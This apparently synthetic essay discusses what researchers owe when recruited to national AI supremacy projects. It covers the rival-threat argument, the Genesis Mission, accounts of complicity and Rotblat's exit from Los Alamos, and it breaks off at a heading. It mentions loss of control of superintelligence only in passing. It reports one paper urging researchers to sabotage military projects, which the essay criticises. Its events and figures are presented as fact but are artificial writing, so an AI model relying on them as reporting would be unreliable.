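# What scientists and engineers owe when recruited to build national AI supremacy

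## National AI projects and the choices open to those recruited

A national AI supremacy project is a state-led or state-directed effort to give one country a lasting lead over all rivals in advanced artificial intelligence. The United States and China have both taken steps towards one, and each depends on a limited number of people who know how to build and test the most capable systems. Suppose US officials write to one of these people, a machine-learning researcher at an American university, and invite her to help her country win. They offer her more computing power than her department could ever buy and say that if the United States does not gain the lead, a hostile state will.

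A scientist or engineer recruited to a national AI project might have a duty to join, be permitted but not obliged to join, or have a duty to refuse. If she joins and later comes to think the project dangerous, she will have to decide whether to argue, leave or tell outsiders what she knows, and whether her loyalty is to her state or to everyone the technology will affect. These questions are separate from whether the state should run the project at all, since she could think the project a mistake and still join to make it safer, or approve of it and still turn down a particular job.

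### How states recruit

The simplest way for a government to recruit technologists is to hire them. In December 2025 the US government announced the US Tech Force, which would initially bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies. Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office, said the programme would "help win the global race for AI dominance", Euronews (2025) reported. The recruiting video compared it to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb in the Second World War, according to The Washington Times (2025).

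DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, offers academics access to the largest AI models and the computing power to study them through AI Forge, which it describes as a forum of universities, leading AI companies and security agencies. The research problems come from a list of national security challenges. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, invited alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It presents the programme as a way to get alignment research into "government and military applications". The appeal therefore also reaches people motivated by safety, whose results may be what makes a system dependable enough for an army to use.

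Most of the talent, however, works for neither the government nor a university department. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), the vast majority of American AI security experts work outside government, including hundreds at companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The institute recommends a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of people with security clearances whom officials could call up in a crisis.

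For now officials reach these people mainly through their employers. One route is the military contract, where the dispute of 2026 concerned all-lawful-use terms: terms that let a government use an AI system for any purpose it considers lawful, with no further limits set by the supplier. Another is political pressure. In June 2026 President Trump floated partial public ownership of AI companies, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported in his words as "a partnership in this revolution". In October he put the director of national intelligence and three other officials in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, whose task, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), includes outreach to AI companies. The force has no statutory authority and no budget, as Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead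 his Super Intelligence Force*, points out. But one of its leaders also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company under investigation has reasons to be helpful. An engineer there could find herself working for a national lead without ever having applied to the government. (Kupor, the Tech Force's recruiter, is another of the four.)

China's best-documented measures restrict AI workers' travel abroad. In March 2025 the authorities reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States. By May 2026, people doing strategically important AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official permission to leave the country, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to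 other private firms* reports that DeepSeek staff had already begun surrendering their passports. Rules in force since 1 July 2026 also restrict firms from sending technical personnel across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. The reports of travel curbs rely on unnamed sources. If they are right, a Chinese researcher may take a job at a private company and later find that the state considers her work a strategic asset, without ever having been invited to join a national project.

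### The rival-threat argument

Recruiters appeal to pay, patriotism and interesting problems, but the moral case for joining depends on the rival-threat argument that taking part is justified because a worse actor would otherwise get the technology first. The steps of the argument are as follows.

1. A rival will build advanced AI.
2. The rival's lead would be worse than ours.
3. Our project lowers the chance that the rival leads.
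4. My work helps our project.
5. So I may, or must, take part.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for the first three steps in a widely read 2024 essay. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to "give a decisive military advantage" to whoever holds it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote the same year that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) criticises the race and quotes both men as advocates of it.

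Facts about the rival's aims and abilities could defeat the first premise. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. By contrast, The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) credits Beijing with copying the wartime formula of talent and steady research money. That is evidence of ambition in AI generally, but it does not show that China wants superintelligence, or wants it for dominance. Rendall and colleagues also cite the absence of the secrecy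 and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, though the travel curbs look like a modest beginning of such controls. The premise is unproven rather than false, and it could become true because people act on it. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already does.

The second premise is a comparison between an American lead and a Chinese one, so evidence about one government alone cannot settle it. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence in the wrong hands could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues call the fear reasonable but reply that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. Katzke and Futerman explain that a system strong enough to overpower foreign states would also give the people who control it unprecedented power over their own country, and that a hurried, secret project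 would leave the public no say. Even if an American lead is dangerous, though, a Chinese lead could be more dangerous. Good evidence that the difference is small would defeat the premise. So would good evidence that neither government would stay in control of the superintelligent system it built, because the nationality of its makers would then hardly matter.

The third premise matters most to the argument because it depends on how the rival responds. Katzke and Futerman challenge it by arguing that their opponents' own assumptions about why winning is so valuable imply that racing is very dangerous. They reason that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it could neutralise a nuclear deterrent and arrived in a sudden leap, since rivals could match gradual progress. But a rival that expected this would have a strong motive to sabotage or attack the project before it was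 complete. A sudden leap is also, in theory, when loss of control is most likely.

Katzke and Futerman therefore think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so restraint collapses even though both would gain from it. In a trust dilemma, the researcher's project would lower the danger only if the rival were going to race regardless. Mutual restraint depends heavily on whether each side can verify what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, but *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on AI and nuclear history, many of which stress how hard software is to monitor. Katzke and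 Futerman also say that their critique does not cover ordinary technological competition, so a researcher whom the government asks to secure its networks can accept the critique in full and still take the job.

Aschenbrenner argues that a comfortable lead would let the leader slow down near the end of the race and use the extra time for safety. Closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous in one of the models Hatz describes, which gives his argument some support. But it works only if the lead lasts and the government is willing to use it for safety. Hatz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that even with security like that at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would be properly aligned. A recruit cannot do much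 about either problem, but she can ask what the project's managers have committed to do with a lead if they get one.

The fourth premise concerns her own contribution, which depends on how replaceable she is. If an equally good candidate would take her place, her joining adds little to the project, and the rival-threat argument gives her little reason to join. People more often use replaceability as an excuse, saying that the work would go ahead without them. She cannot consistently claim both that the project needs her and that it would do just as well without her. Being hard to replace gives her a stronger reason to join a good project, but it also makes her more responsible for what she contributes to a bad one.

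Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion that she *may* take part also requires that the work is not wrong in itself, which no fact about China can establish. The conclusion that she *must* take part further requires that no other use of her skills would serve the same end equally well, and that the sacrifice is not too great. Philosophers discuss this last condition as demandingness, meaning how much a moral duty may require a person to give up before it stops being a duty. The premises can also stop being true while the work goes on, as they did for Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left Los Alamos in 1944.

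### Six options

Someone in her position has more choices than yes and no. In order of rising conflict with the state, they are:

1. Take part, and do the work as asked.
2. Object inside, by arguing with managers, signing internal letters or asking for limits on how others use the results, while continuing to work.
3. Refuse a task, for instance anything to do with choosing targets, and keep the job.
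4. Decline to join, or resign.
5. Disclose what she knows to someone outside who could act on it.
6. Help the other side, by passing knowledge or materials to the rival state.

The order reflects how strongly the state is likely to resist each option, not which option is right. It also varies by country. An American academic can decline a grant without legal risk, but a Chinese engineer who resigns may need a permit to go abroad.

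Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others carry out. It is the main worry for someone who takes part in a project, and objecting from inside does not obviously remove it, since the objector's work still goes into the product. Conscientious refusal means declining assigned or offered work because one judges it wrong, rather than for an unrelated reason such as a long commute. It can take the form of refusing a task, declining to join or resigning.

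Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger known from inside an organisation to someone who could act on it, without the organisation's consent. A confidential report to a legislator and a leak to a newspaper both count, though a state will treat them very differently. Helping the rival differs from whistleblowing because the recipient is a competing power with aims of its own. People who defend it usually appeal to internationalist loyalty, an allegiance to humanity or to the world scientific community that may override allegiance to one's own state. That loyalty could also lead a person to resign, or to stay and argue for a treaty, so it does not by itself favour espionage.

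### The atomic bomb as a comparison, and its limits

People discussing these choices constantly refer to the atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) judges that the nuclear comparison has "won out" over the fifty or more that people have tried for AI. A US congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Scientific American reported that the order that launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme of AI for science, makes the same comparison.

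For the individual recruit, the comparison with the atomic bomb project has a real basis. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, recounts how the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 to urge American work on the bomb before Germany could succeed, which is nearly the same argument about a rival that is made today. Posner adds that the scientists had deep concerns almost from the outset and knew the dangers better than anyone, yet felt powerless to impose limits, and that AI researchers are raising similar alarms now. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the same history, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound responsibility. The two readings are more compatible than they seem, because the state needed its physicists to build the bomb but not to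 decide how to use it. If that is right, a researcher's bargaining power is greatest early, when she knows least about what the project will become.

The comparison also fails because AI is a general-purpose technology. A physicist at Los Alamos knew that she was helping to build a weapon, whereas a researcher who improves a model's reasoning improves it for both drug design and planning air strikes. The researcher can seldom tell which wrong, if any, her work contributes to, so it is harder to judge whether she is complicit.

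The wartime project also belonged to the state, whereas private companies build most advanced AI and their heads decide when to release it. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks this is what separates the present from the Manhattan Project. He sees "trillionaire greed, junk bonds" and improvised finance, rather than the moral struggle of bomb-makers that others see. Private ownership gives a researcher more employers to choose from. It also gives her a reason to check the first premise for herself, because some of the people who warn her about China stand to profit if she believes them.

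Finally, AI has no single moment of use. Scientists who objected to the bomb in 1945 could focus on one decision, whether to drop it on a city. Gibbons notes that the harm from a released AI model comes later, when other people use it maliciously at scale. She is describing commercial releases, and a secret state project to build superintelligence would look more like Los Alamos. Katzke and Futerman observe that the case for racing requires superintelligence to resemble the bomb, as a single development that suddenly shifts the balance of power. But most recruits in 2026 are joining more loosely organized projects. They will work on components, data and tests that pass through many offices before anyone is harmed. This creates the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which very many people each contributed a little.

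## The Genesis Mission and responsibility shared among thousands

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) states that the United States is in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and needs a national effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The mission is the closest thing the United States has to a declared national AI supremacy project, but most of its projects are ordinary civilian science. Anyone who joins has to work out how far she would be responsible for parts of the mission she may never see.

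### What the order set up

The mission's main product is the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers to federal scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. Trump gave the energy secretary 270 days to try to show it working on at least one national challenge. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the platform will draw on 17 national laboratories and roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. Those 40,000 already worked for the department, so many may have become part of the mission without being recruited.

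The department gave the mission three aims. The energy aim covers nuclear power, fusion and the electricity grid, and the science aim includes quantum computing. The security aim covers AI for national security missions, materials for defence, and systems to keep the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable. Brandon Williams, head of the department's nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), said his staff would use AI to "strengthen our deterrents".

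A year later the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, a new supercomputer called Lux, and $2.5 billion worth of AI tools and computing from its partners, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Public money has been harder to get. McKenzie (2025) noted in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that the order committed none. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, federal agencies have since committed more than $5 billion, but both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow the mission about $468 million. Darío Gil, the mission's director, said in Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026)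 that he also wants a trained workforce of 100,000 scientists and engineers within a decade.

Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). The twelve larger awards total $159 million and fund projects including a simulated fusion device, a database of RNA structures and better ways to tap geothermal heat (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

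The weapons work is smaller but easy to find. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* lists a challenge on design, production and "nuclear deterrence outcomes", and the think tank IFP summarised one goal of the challenges as "deploying more and better nuclear weapons". NNSA (2026) called Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that the agency designed with AI and two of its supercomputers, the "first tangible demonstration" of the platform. In May 2026 its scientists twice dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet over a US Army test range in Utah. NNSA does not describe Aires Tide as a weapon, but it plans to use the flight data to improve later systems that it designs and builds the same way.

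### Who answers for a shared result

An engineer might maintain the platform's AI agents, programs that plan and carry out steps of a research task. A university team might use them to design enzymes, and the same agents could help a weapons designer at Los Alamos whom she will never meet. Because of classification, she might never learn of it, much as an AI company may be unable to see what a military customer does with its model. Although she has built no part of any weapon, she cannot say that her work has nothing to do with the designer's, because a shared platform is meant to let work done once serve every user.

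This is the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described among government officials. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. In the Genesis Mission, blaming those at the top would mean singling out Gil or the energy secretary, neither of whom can follow what hundreds of teams are doing. Blaming the whole organisation would spread the blame so evenly that no individual would have a particular reason to act differently.

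Thompson rejects both and argues for personal responsibility, which depends on whether a person's act helped to cause the outcome and whether she did it willingly. She can contest the first condition by claiming that her work made no difference, and the second by pleading that she did not know or had no choice. The causal test is manageable for a handful of officials, but with tens of thousands of contributors it is no longer obvious what "helped to cause" means, and philosophers have given at least four answers.

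### One contributor among 40,000

Suppose that 40,000 people contribute to an AI system and that their government then uses it in an unjust attack that kills 1,000 civilians.

One answer is to divide responsibility equally, so that each contributor answers for 1,000 ÷ 40,000 deaths, or one fortieth of a death. An advantage is that the shares add up to the total harm, but a government could then reduce everyone's guilt by hiring more people. If the workforce grew to the 100,000 that Gil hopes for, our engineer would answer for only a hundredth of a death while doing exactly the same job.

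The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a different argument against the idea of shares in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a hundred trapped miners whom four people can save by standing together on a platform. If one of the four leaves, a fifth person will take her place, and she can save ten other people on her own. If each rescuer is credited with an equal share, she saves 25 people by staying and only ten by leaving, so she ought to stay, even though leaving would raise the total saved from 100 to 110.

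Someone impressed by the miners may prefer the second answer, that a person is responsible only for her marginal effect, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without her. What this implies for the engineer depends on how the project is staffed:

- If the system could have been built with 500 fewer people, her absence would have changed nothing and she answers for no deaths. The same is true of each of her colleagues, so 1,000 people are dead and nobody is responsible.
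- If the project needed every one of the 40,000, each of them answers for all 1,000 deaths.
- If the work took a year and everyone contributed equally, her absence would have delayed it by about thirteen minutes.

She will rarely know which of these describes her project. If she thinks there is a 1 in 40,000 chance that her work is decisive, her expected effect is one fortieth of a death, the same as her share. People tend to treat such a small chance as zero, which Parfit considered a mistake when the stakes are high. The marginal answer is still the right one if she wants to know what resigning would achieve. But it is a poor account of guilt, because by that measure all 40,000 people can be innocent of something they plainly did together.

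Parfit held that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He described a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims too slightly for any victim to notice. Together they cause agony, and Parfit concluded that each torturer acts wrongly. To exclude bystanders, he defined the group that does the harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently.

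In the version with 500 people to spare, any 501 contributors could have stopped the attack by leaving together, and our engineer belongs to many such groups. Her work may therefore be wrong even though her own departure would have saved no one, and hiring more people would not make it less wrong. But the electrician who keeps the building running may also belong to such a group. By Parfit's test, many people took part in the wrong, but the test does not distinguish those who designed the attack system from those who maintained the building.

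Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), looks instead at what each person meant to be doing. On his view, someone who intentionally does her part in a joint act is accountable for what the group does, whatever difference her own part makes. One of his examples is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, where any single aircrew's bombs added very little to the firestorm. If 2,000 of the 40,000 knowingly worked on the attack system, each of them, including a programmer whose code turned out to be useless, is accountable for the 1,000 deaths. The other 38,000, who were working on fusion or enzymes, are not accountable in this way.

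That result depends on how one describes the aim they share. The fusion scientist has no part in the attack if the aim is cheap fusion power, but she may have joined the enterprise that carried it out if the aim is "technological dominance", a phrase from Trump's order. The narrower description seems fairer to most of the staff, who do not choose their experiments based on the order's preamble. A recruit who took the job because she wanted her country to dominate has a weaker claim to that description.

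Of the four answers, Kutz's best explains why the people who knowingly built the system cannot escape responsibility by pointing to how many others took part. Parfit's is still needed for people who do not share the aim but can see what their work and other people's work do together. For example, a fusion scientist who learns that the weapons designers rely on her software does not come to share their purpose, but she now knows which set of acts her work belongs to.

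### Degrees of complicity

None of this settles how much blame each person deserves. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for humanitarian organisations, and the philosopher Robert Goodin took up that question in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Their account can be written as a sum:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility here depends on how freely the person acted and on what she knew or should have known. Badness is how bad the main wrong was. Contribution depends on, among other things, how close her act was to the wrong and how essential it was. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the sum still shows how blame depends on them. A person who could not have known what she was contributing to has no responsibility, so both terms are zero. A person who contributes almost nothing but wants the wrong to happen is still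 to blame because of the second term.

Suppose the wrong is an unlawful air strike on a block of flats that an AI targeting system selected. The chip engineer in the table works on a project similar to the Genesis project led by the physics laboratory Fermilab, which aims to design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold. Such chips are useful in particle detectors and presumably also in military satellites.

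| | Closeness to the strike | Knowledge | Shared purpose | How essential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip engineer | Many steps away, with other people's decisions in between | Knows that armed forces buy such chips, but not of this use | Normally none | Possibly very, if few others can design the part |
| Model trainer | Several steps away, since others adapt the model | Can learn from public documents who uses it | None, unless she wanted military uses | Very, for what the model can do; hardly, for one strike |
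| Targeting specialist | One or two steps away | Knows what the system is for and may have seen its error rates | Wants the system to find targets, though not to kill civilians | Very, for this system |

The targeting specialist comes out as the most complicit because she is close to the strike and knows what her work is for. But Lepora and Goodin's second term does not automatically count against her, because wanting an army to hit its enemies is different from wanting it to hit a block of flats. If she had seen that the system often mistook homes for military sites and said nothing, her blame would come mainly from the first term.

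The chip engineer may be the hardest of the three to replace and yet the least to blame. Her scarce skill makes her contribution larger but gives her no knowledge of where the chip will go. If a manager told her that the next batch was for a targeting system, her responsibility would rise, even though her work hadn't changed.

The model trainer's responsibility, too, depends mostly on what she knows, and she can learn more while her job stays the same. A researcher who joined the Genesis Mission in early 2026 to train models for biology might sincerely have thought of it as a science programme, though the launch announcement stated its security aim. Since June 2026, when NNSA announced Aires Tide, she has had less excuse for not asking which of her models the weapons laboratories use.

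How freely people join is also less clear than it looks. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that federal funding for scientific research as a whole is due to fall in 2027 even as agencies put $5 billion into AI for science. Gil has disputed reports that his office is moving research money into the mission, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. If other grants do become scarce, a young physicist who accepts a Genesis award acts less freely than one with three offers. That would reduce her blame somewhat, but she would still be far from compelled to join.

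### Whether designing weapons is wrong in itself

So far the strike has been wrong by assumption. Most military research does not lead directly to an obvious crime, and many people think that arming a decent state is a service to it. The philosopher John Forge disagrees. In *Designed to Kill* (2012) he argues that weapons research is wrong, roughly as follows:

1. Weapons are means of harming people, and that is what their designers make them for.
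2. Providing the means to harm people is wrong unless there is a justification for it.
3. A design outlasts the situation in which someone produced it, and the designer cannot control who will use it later or why.
4. So a justification that appeals to the present situation, such as a just war, cannot cover what the designer has done.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Mikhail Kalashnikov said he designed his rifle to defend his country, but militias and child soldiers around the world went on to use it for decades. Software is easier to copy than a rifle, so a state may find it even harder to keep control of a targeting system it paid for.

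The usual argument for designing weapons begins with the right of self-defence. If a state may defend its people against attack, and can do so only with weapons that somebody has designed, then designing some weapons must be permissible. Deterrence seems to make the case easier to argue, since a weapon that prevents a war may never hurt anyone. Forge replies that deterrence and defence are secondary purposes. A weapon deters only because it can do harm, and the same missile can protect a country or help to invade its neighbour.

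Both points are true, but they are not enough to justify the prohibition Forge argues for. If only scientists in states that would use weapons justly accepted his argument, new designs would go mainly to aggressors, and the people they attacked would suffer for the scientists' refusal. An engineer who improves air defences for a city under bombardment can weigh the lives she will probably save this year against misuse that may or may not come later. It is hard to see why the possible misuse must always outweigh the lives saved. Forge does establish that a designer has to justify more than the use her own government intends today. A recruit to an AI weapons project should ask how easily others could copy or steal the system, and whether its makers could later disable it.

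Self-defence also justifies less than people who invoke it sometimes suppose. It justifies enough strength to resist or deter an attack, but Trump's order refers to "global strategic leadership", and a state could have a secure deterrent without leading the world in any field.

Forge's case against weapons research does not directly apply to the chip engineer or the model trainer, because their products are not meant to harm people. But they could still be responsible for harm under the view he defended in an earlier book, *The Responsible Scientist* (2008), that scientists are responsible for the outcomes they ought to have foreseen, not only for those they intended.

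### AI researchers on their own part

Some AI researchers have started to apply such questions to themselves. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) describes AI researchers as "implicated subjects" in relation to AI-enabled weapons. The scholar Michael Rothberg uses this term for people who contribute to a harmful system or benefit from it without controlling it or directly doing the harm. The benefits the paper lists for AI researchers include salaries, grants and social status.

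Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia particularly criticize the idea that basic research is innocent. They draw on a study by David Widder and colleagues of Pentagon grant solicitations from 2007 to 2023, which concluded that the label "basic research" gives scientists moral cover while enlisting them in a military agenda. Some of the solicitations listed training students "for the defense workforce" as a criterion. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia also cite an estimate that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI-related spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to about $4.3 billion in 2023, or 95 per cent of all such federal funding.

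They advise researchers to turn down military money where they can, to form unions and coalitions, and to consider strikes and whistleblowing. They say those who cannot avoid the money should examine what their work contributes to and look for collective ways to sabotage the military agenda. Sabotage goes much further than refusal, since a person who sabotages a project while drawing its pay deceives her colleagues and might leave a dangerous system less reliable.

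The argument also has a gap because Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who say openly that they regard any killing as a profound and irreparable harm, do not weigh self-defence or deterrence against it. A reader who accepts that some wars are just will learn from them how her work reaches the battlefield, but will still have to decide whether it should. The word "implicated" helps her only a little with that decision, since they chose it to avoid assigning guilt and it applies to both the targeting specialist and the theorist with a small Pentagon grant. Lepora and Goodin's factors distinguish the two better.

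A second paper, *Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026), bears on the excuse of ignorance. The three graduate students who wrote it recorded 16 hours of discussion about their own training in AI. In one course, an assignment on insurance risk required them to delete patients whose records were statistically unusual. A discussion question invited them to reflect on the people they were removing, but they then had to remove them anyway because an automatic grader would accept nothing else. They use "affect abstraction" to mean the emotional distance that researchers put between themselves and their work to tolerate the harms they witness.

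This testimony comes from three people, and the example concerns insurance rather than war, but what it describes is plausible. If students learn early that ethical doubts never change the assignment, some will stop having them, and later they will truthfully say that they never thought about the military use of their model. On Lepora and Goodin's account, that would excuse them only if they had no reason to ask about it.

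How much a person can do about what she learns depends on her position. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia point out that tenured professors can influence which partnerships a department accepts, while students and junior researchers have little say, and foreign students may face additional risks if they protest. A professor who leads one of the 168 university projects could ask the Department of Energy in writing whether the weapons laboratories will use her team's models, and withdraw if she dislikes the answer. Her doctoral student, whose visa may depend on the same grant, would give up far more by withdrawing.

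## Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Manhattan Project in December 1944. Holdren wrote in *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany would not get the bomb. He had joined because of a version of the rival-threat argument and left when its first premise proved false.

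### Joining to deter Hitler

Early in 1939, in Warsaw, Rotblat found that uranium nuclei release neutrons when they split. He realized almost at once that a chain reaction might make a bomb, and he tried to put the idea aside. That spring he moved to the University of Liverpool. On a visit home in August, he showed his calculations to his former teacher, Ludwik Wertenstein, and asked whether he should work on a bomb. Rotblat recalled fifty years later, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, that Wertenstein would not decide for him but said he would not do it himself. Germany invaded Poland just after Rotblat got back to England. In November he proposed bomb research to James Chadwick, who ran the Liverpool physics department.

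Rotblat and two assistants made measurements that went into a 1941 British report. According to Finney (2007), in *Joseph Rotblat*, the report was critical to starting a serious bomb programme. Because Rotblat had proposed the work himself, he later felt more responsible for it than colleagues whom others had recruited.

Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb because he thought that if Hitler might have one, the Allies needed their own to deter him from using his. Deterrence required the Allies to have a bomb by the time Germany did, but not to keep a lasting lead.

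Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944 with Chadwick's British team. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", describes a dinner at the Chadwicks' house that March. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting the enemy he thought he was working against. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who came to Rotblat's room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, added to his unease by predicting a nuclear arms race between East and West.

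Late in the year Chadwick told him that Germany had given up its bomb project. With that, Rotblat wrote, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", and he asked to leave. The security chief then produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting an acquaintance in Santa Fe, though with Chadwick's permission. Much of the rest was invented, and he could disprove it because the agents had supplied dates. The security chief admitted that the file was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, Tola, whom the war had trapped in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

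### How far to trust his memory

Rotblat did not publish this account until four decades later, and Groves's remark is the hardest part of it to check. The historian Stan Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, points out that Groves was at Los Alamos twice in March 1944. Groves testified in 1954 that, from about two weeks after he took charge, he had no illusion "but that Russia was our enemy". Both points make the remark plausible. But in 1989 Rotblat remembered Groves describing the Soviet Union as one purpose of the bomb, whereas the essay has him calling it "the real purpose". The difference matters because a bomb meant partly for use against the Soviets could still have deterred Hitler. In any case, Rotblat stayed for about eight more months, and he said he decided to leave because of the news about Germany.

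Historians have more doubts about how Rotblat left. His biographer Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated than the moralistic account" but "no less noble". Wellerstein reports that Brown has also argued that Rotblat was partly pushed out. Groves was alarmed that French scientists attached to the project wanted to go home to liberated Paris and see their old boss, a known communist. Chadwick could calm the quarrel by removing foreigners from the British team, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. Chadwick also wanted Rotblat's expertise back in Liverpool.

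Rotblat wrote that a box holding all his documents vanished on the train to New York. Yet many of his Los Alamos papers survive in a Cambridge archive. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* identifies other documents there that do not fit parts of his story.

These doubts bear more on how much he sacrificed by leaving than on whether his reason was good. If his superior was content to see him go and had work waiting for him, he gave up less than the legend suggests. An American colleague with no post to return to would have risked more by leaving.

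### What the Allies knew about the German bomb

Germany abandoned its attempt to build a bomb in 1942, about when the American project was getting under way. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that the British knew by that summer that the German work was only exploratory, because heavy water, a material for reactors, was going to several scattered laboratories. This popular history probably reads too much into those deliveries, since small experiments in 1942 did not rule out a large programme in 1943. Preston (2017), a Columbia University student thesis, describes analysts piecing together fragments from many sources and assuming the worst.

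Chadwick once told Rotblat that the Germans were building strange structures on the Channel coast, perhaps to fire radioactive material at London, and asked him whether that was feasible. Rotblat calculated that the Germans could not make enough of the material.

Rotblat dated Chadwick's decisive news to October 1944. That surprised Martin Sherwin, the historian who interviewed him, because the best evidence came later, from the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies across Europe to investigate German atomic research. In November the team reached Strasbourg, where the physicist Samuel Goudsmit found what he later called "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Rotblat insisted on October and supposed that intelligence officers had learned something earlier.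 He may have misremembered the month, but either one fits his departure at Christmas.

Norris writes that the Alsos findings convinced Groves by about the start of December, and that Groves tried to limit what the scientists heard so they would keep working. Goudsmit probably told some of them anyway, but it is not clear how many knew, or when.

Groves had the main duty to tell the scientists. He had the evidence, and many of them were working for him because they believed Germany was building a bomb. By withholding the evidence, he let them keep working under a belief he knew to be false. He could have replied that the news would reveal how closely the Allies were watching German physics, and thus that they had their own project. That is a reason not to announce it to thousands of people, but hardly a reason to keep it from the senior scientists, who already knew far more dangerous secrets.

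The staff had a smaller duty to think about what they could see and to ask questions. Rotblat had grasped soon after he arrived that if the United States, with its factories untouched by bombs, needed such an enormous effort to build a bomb, Germany was unlikely to manage it in the middle of a losing war. Anyone at Los Alamos could have reasoned the same way without seeing a secret document. The inference justified asking a group leader about the German program, though it did not prove that Germany had no bomb. Staff who asked and got no answer can fairly plead ignorance, much more so than those who suspected the answer and preferred not to ask.

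An AI researcher who joins a national project because of China would similarly depend on her employers to learn whether the threat had faded, since the best evidence about a secret Chinese programme would also be secret. The director of national intelligence would be best placed to tell her, but also helps to lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which the threat helps to justify.

### Conditional participation

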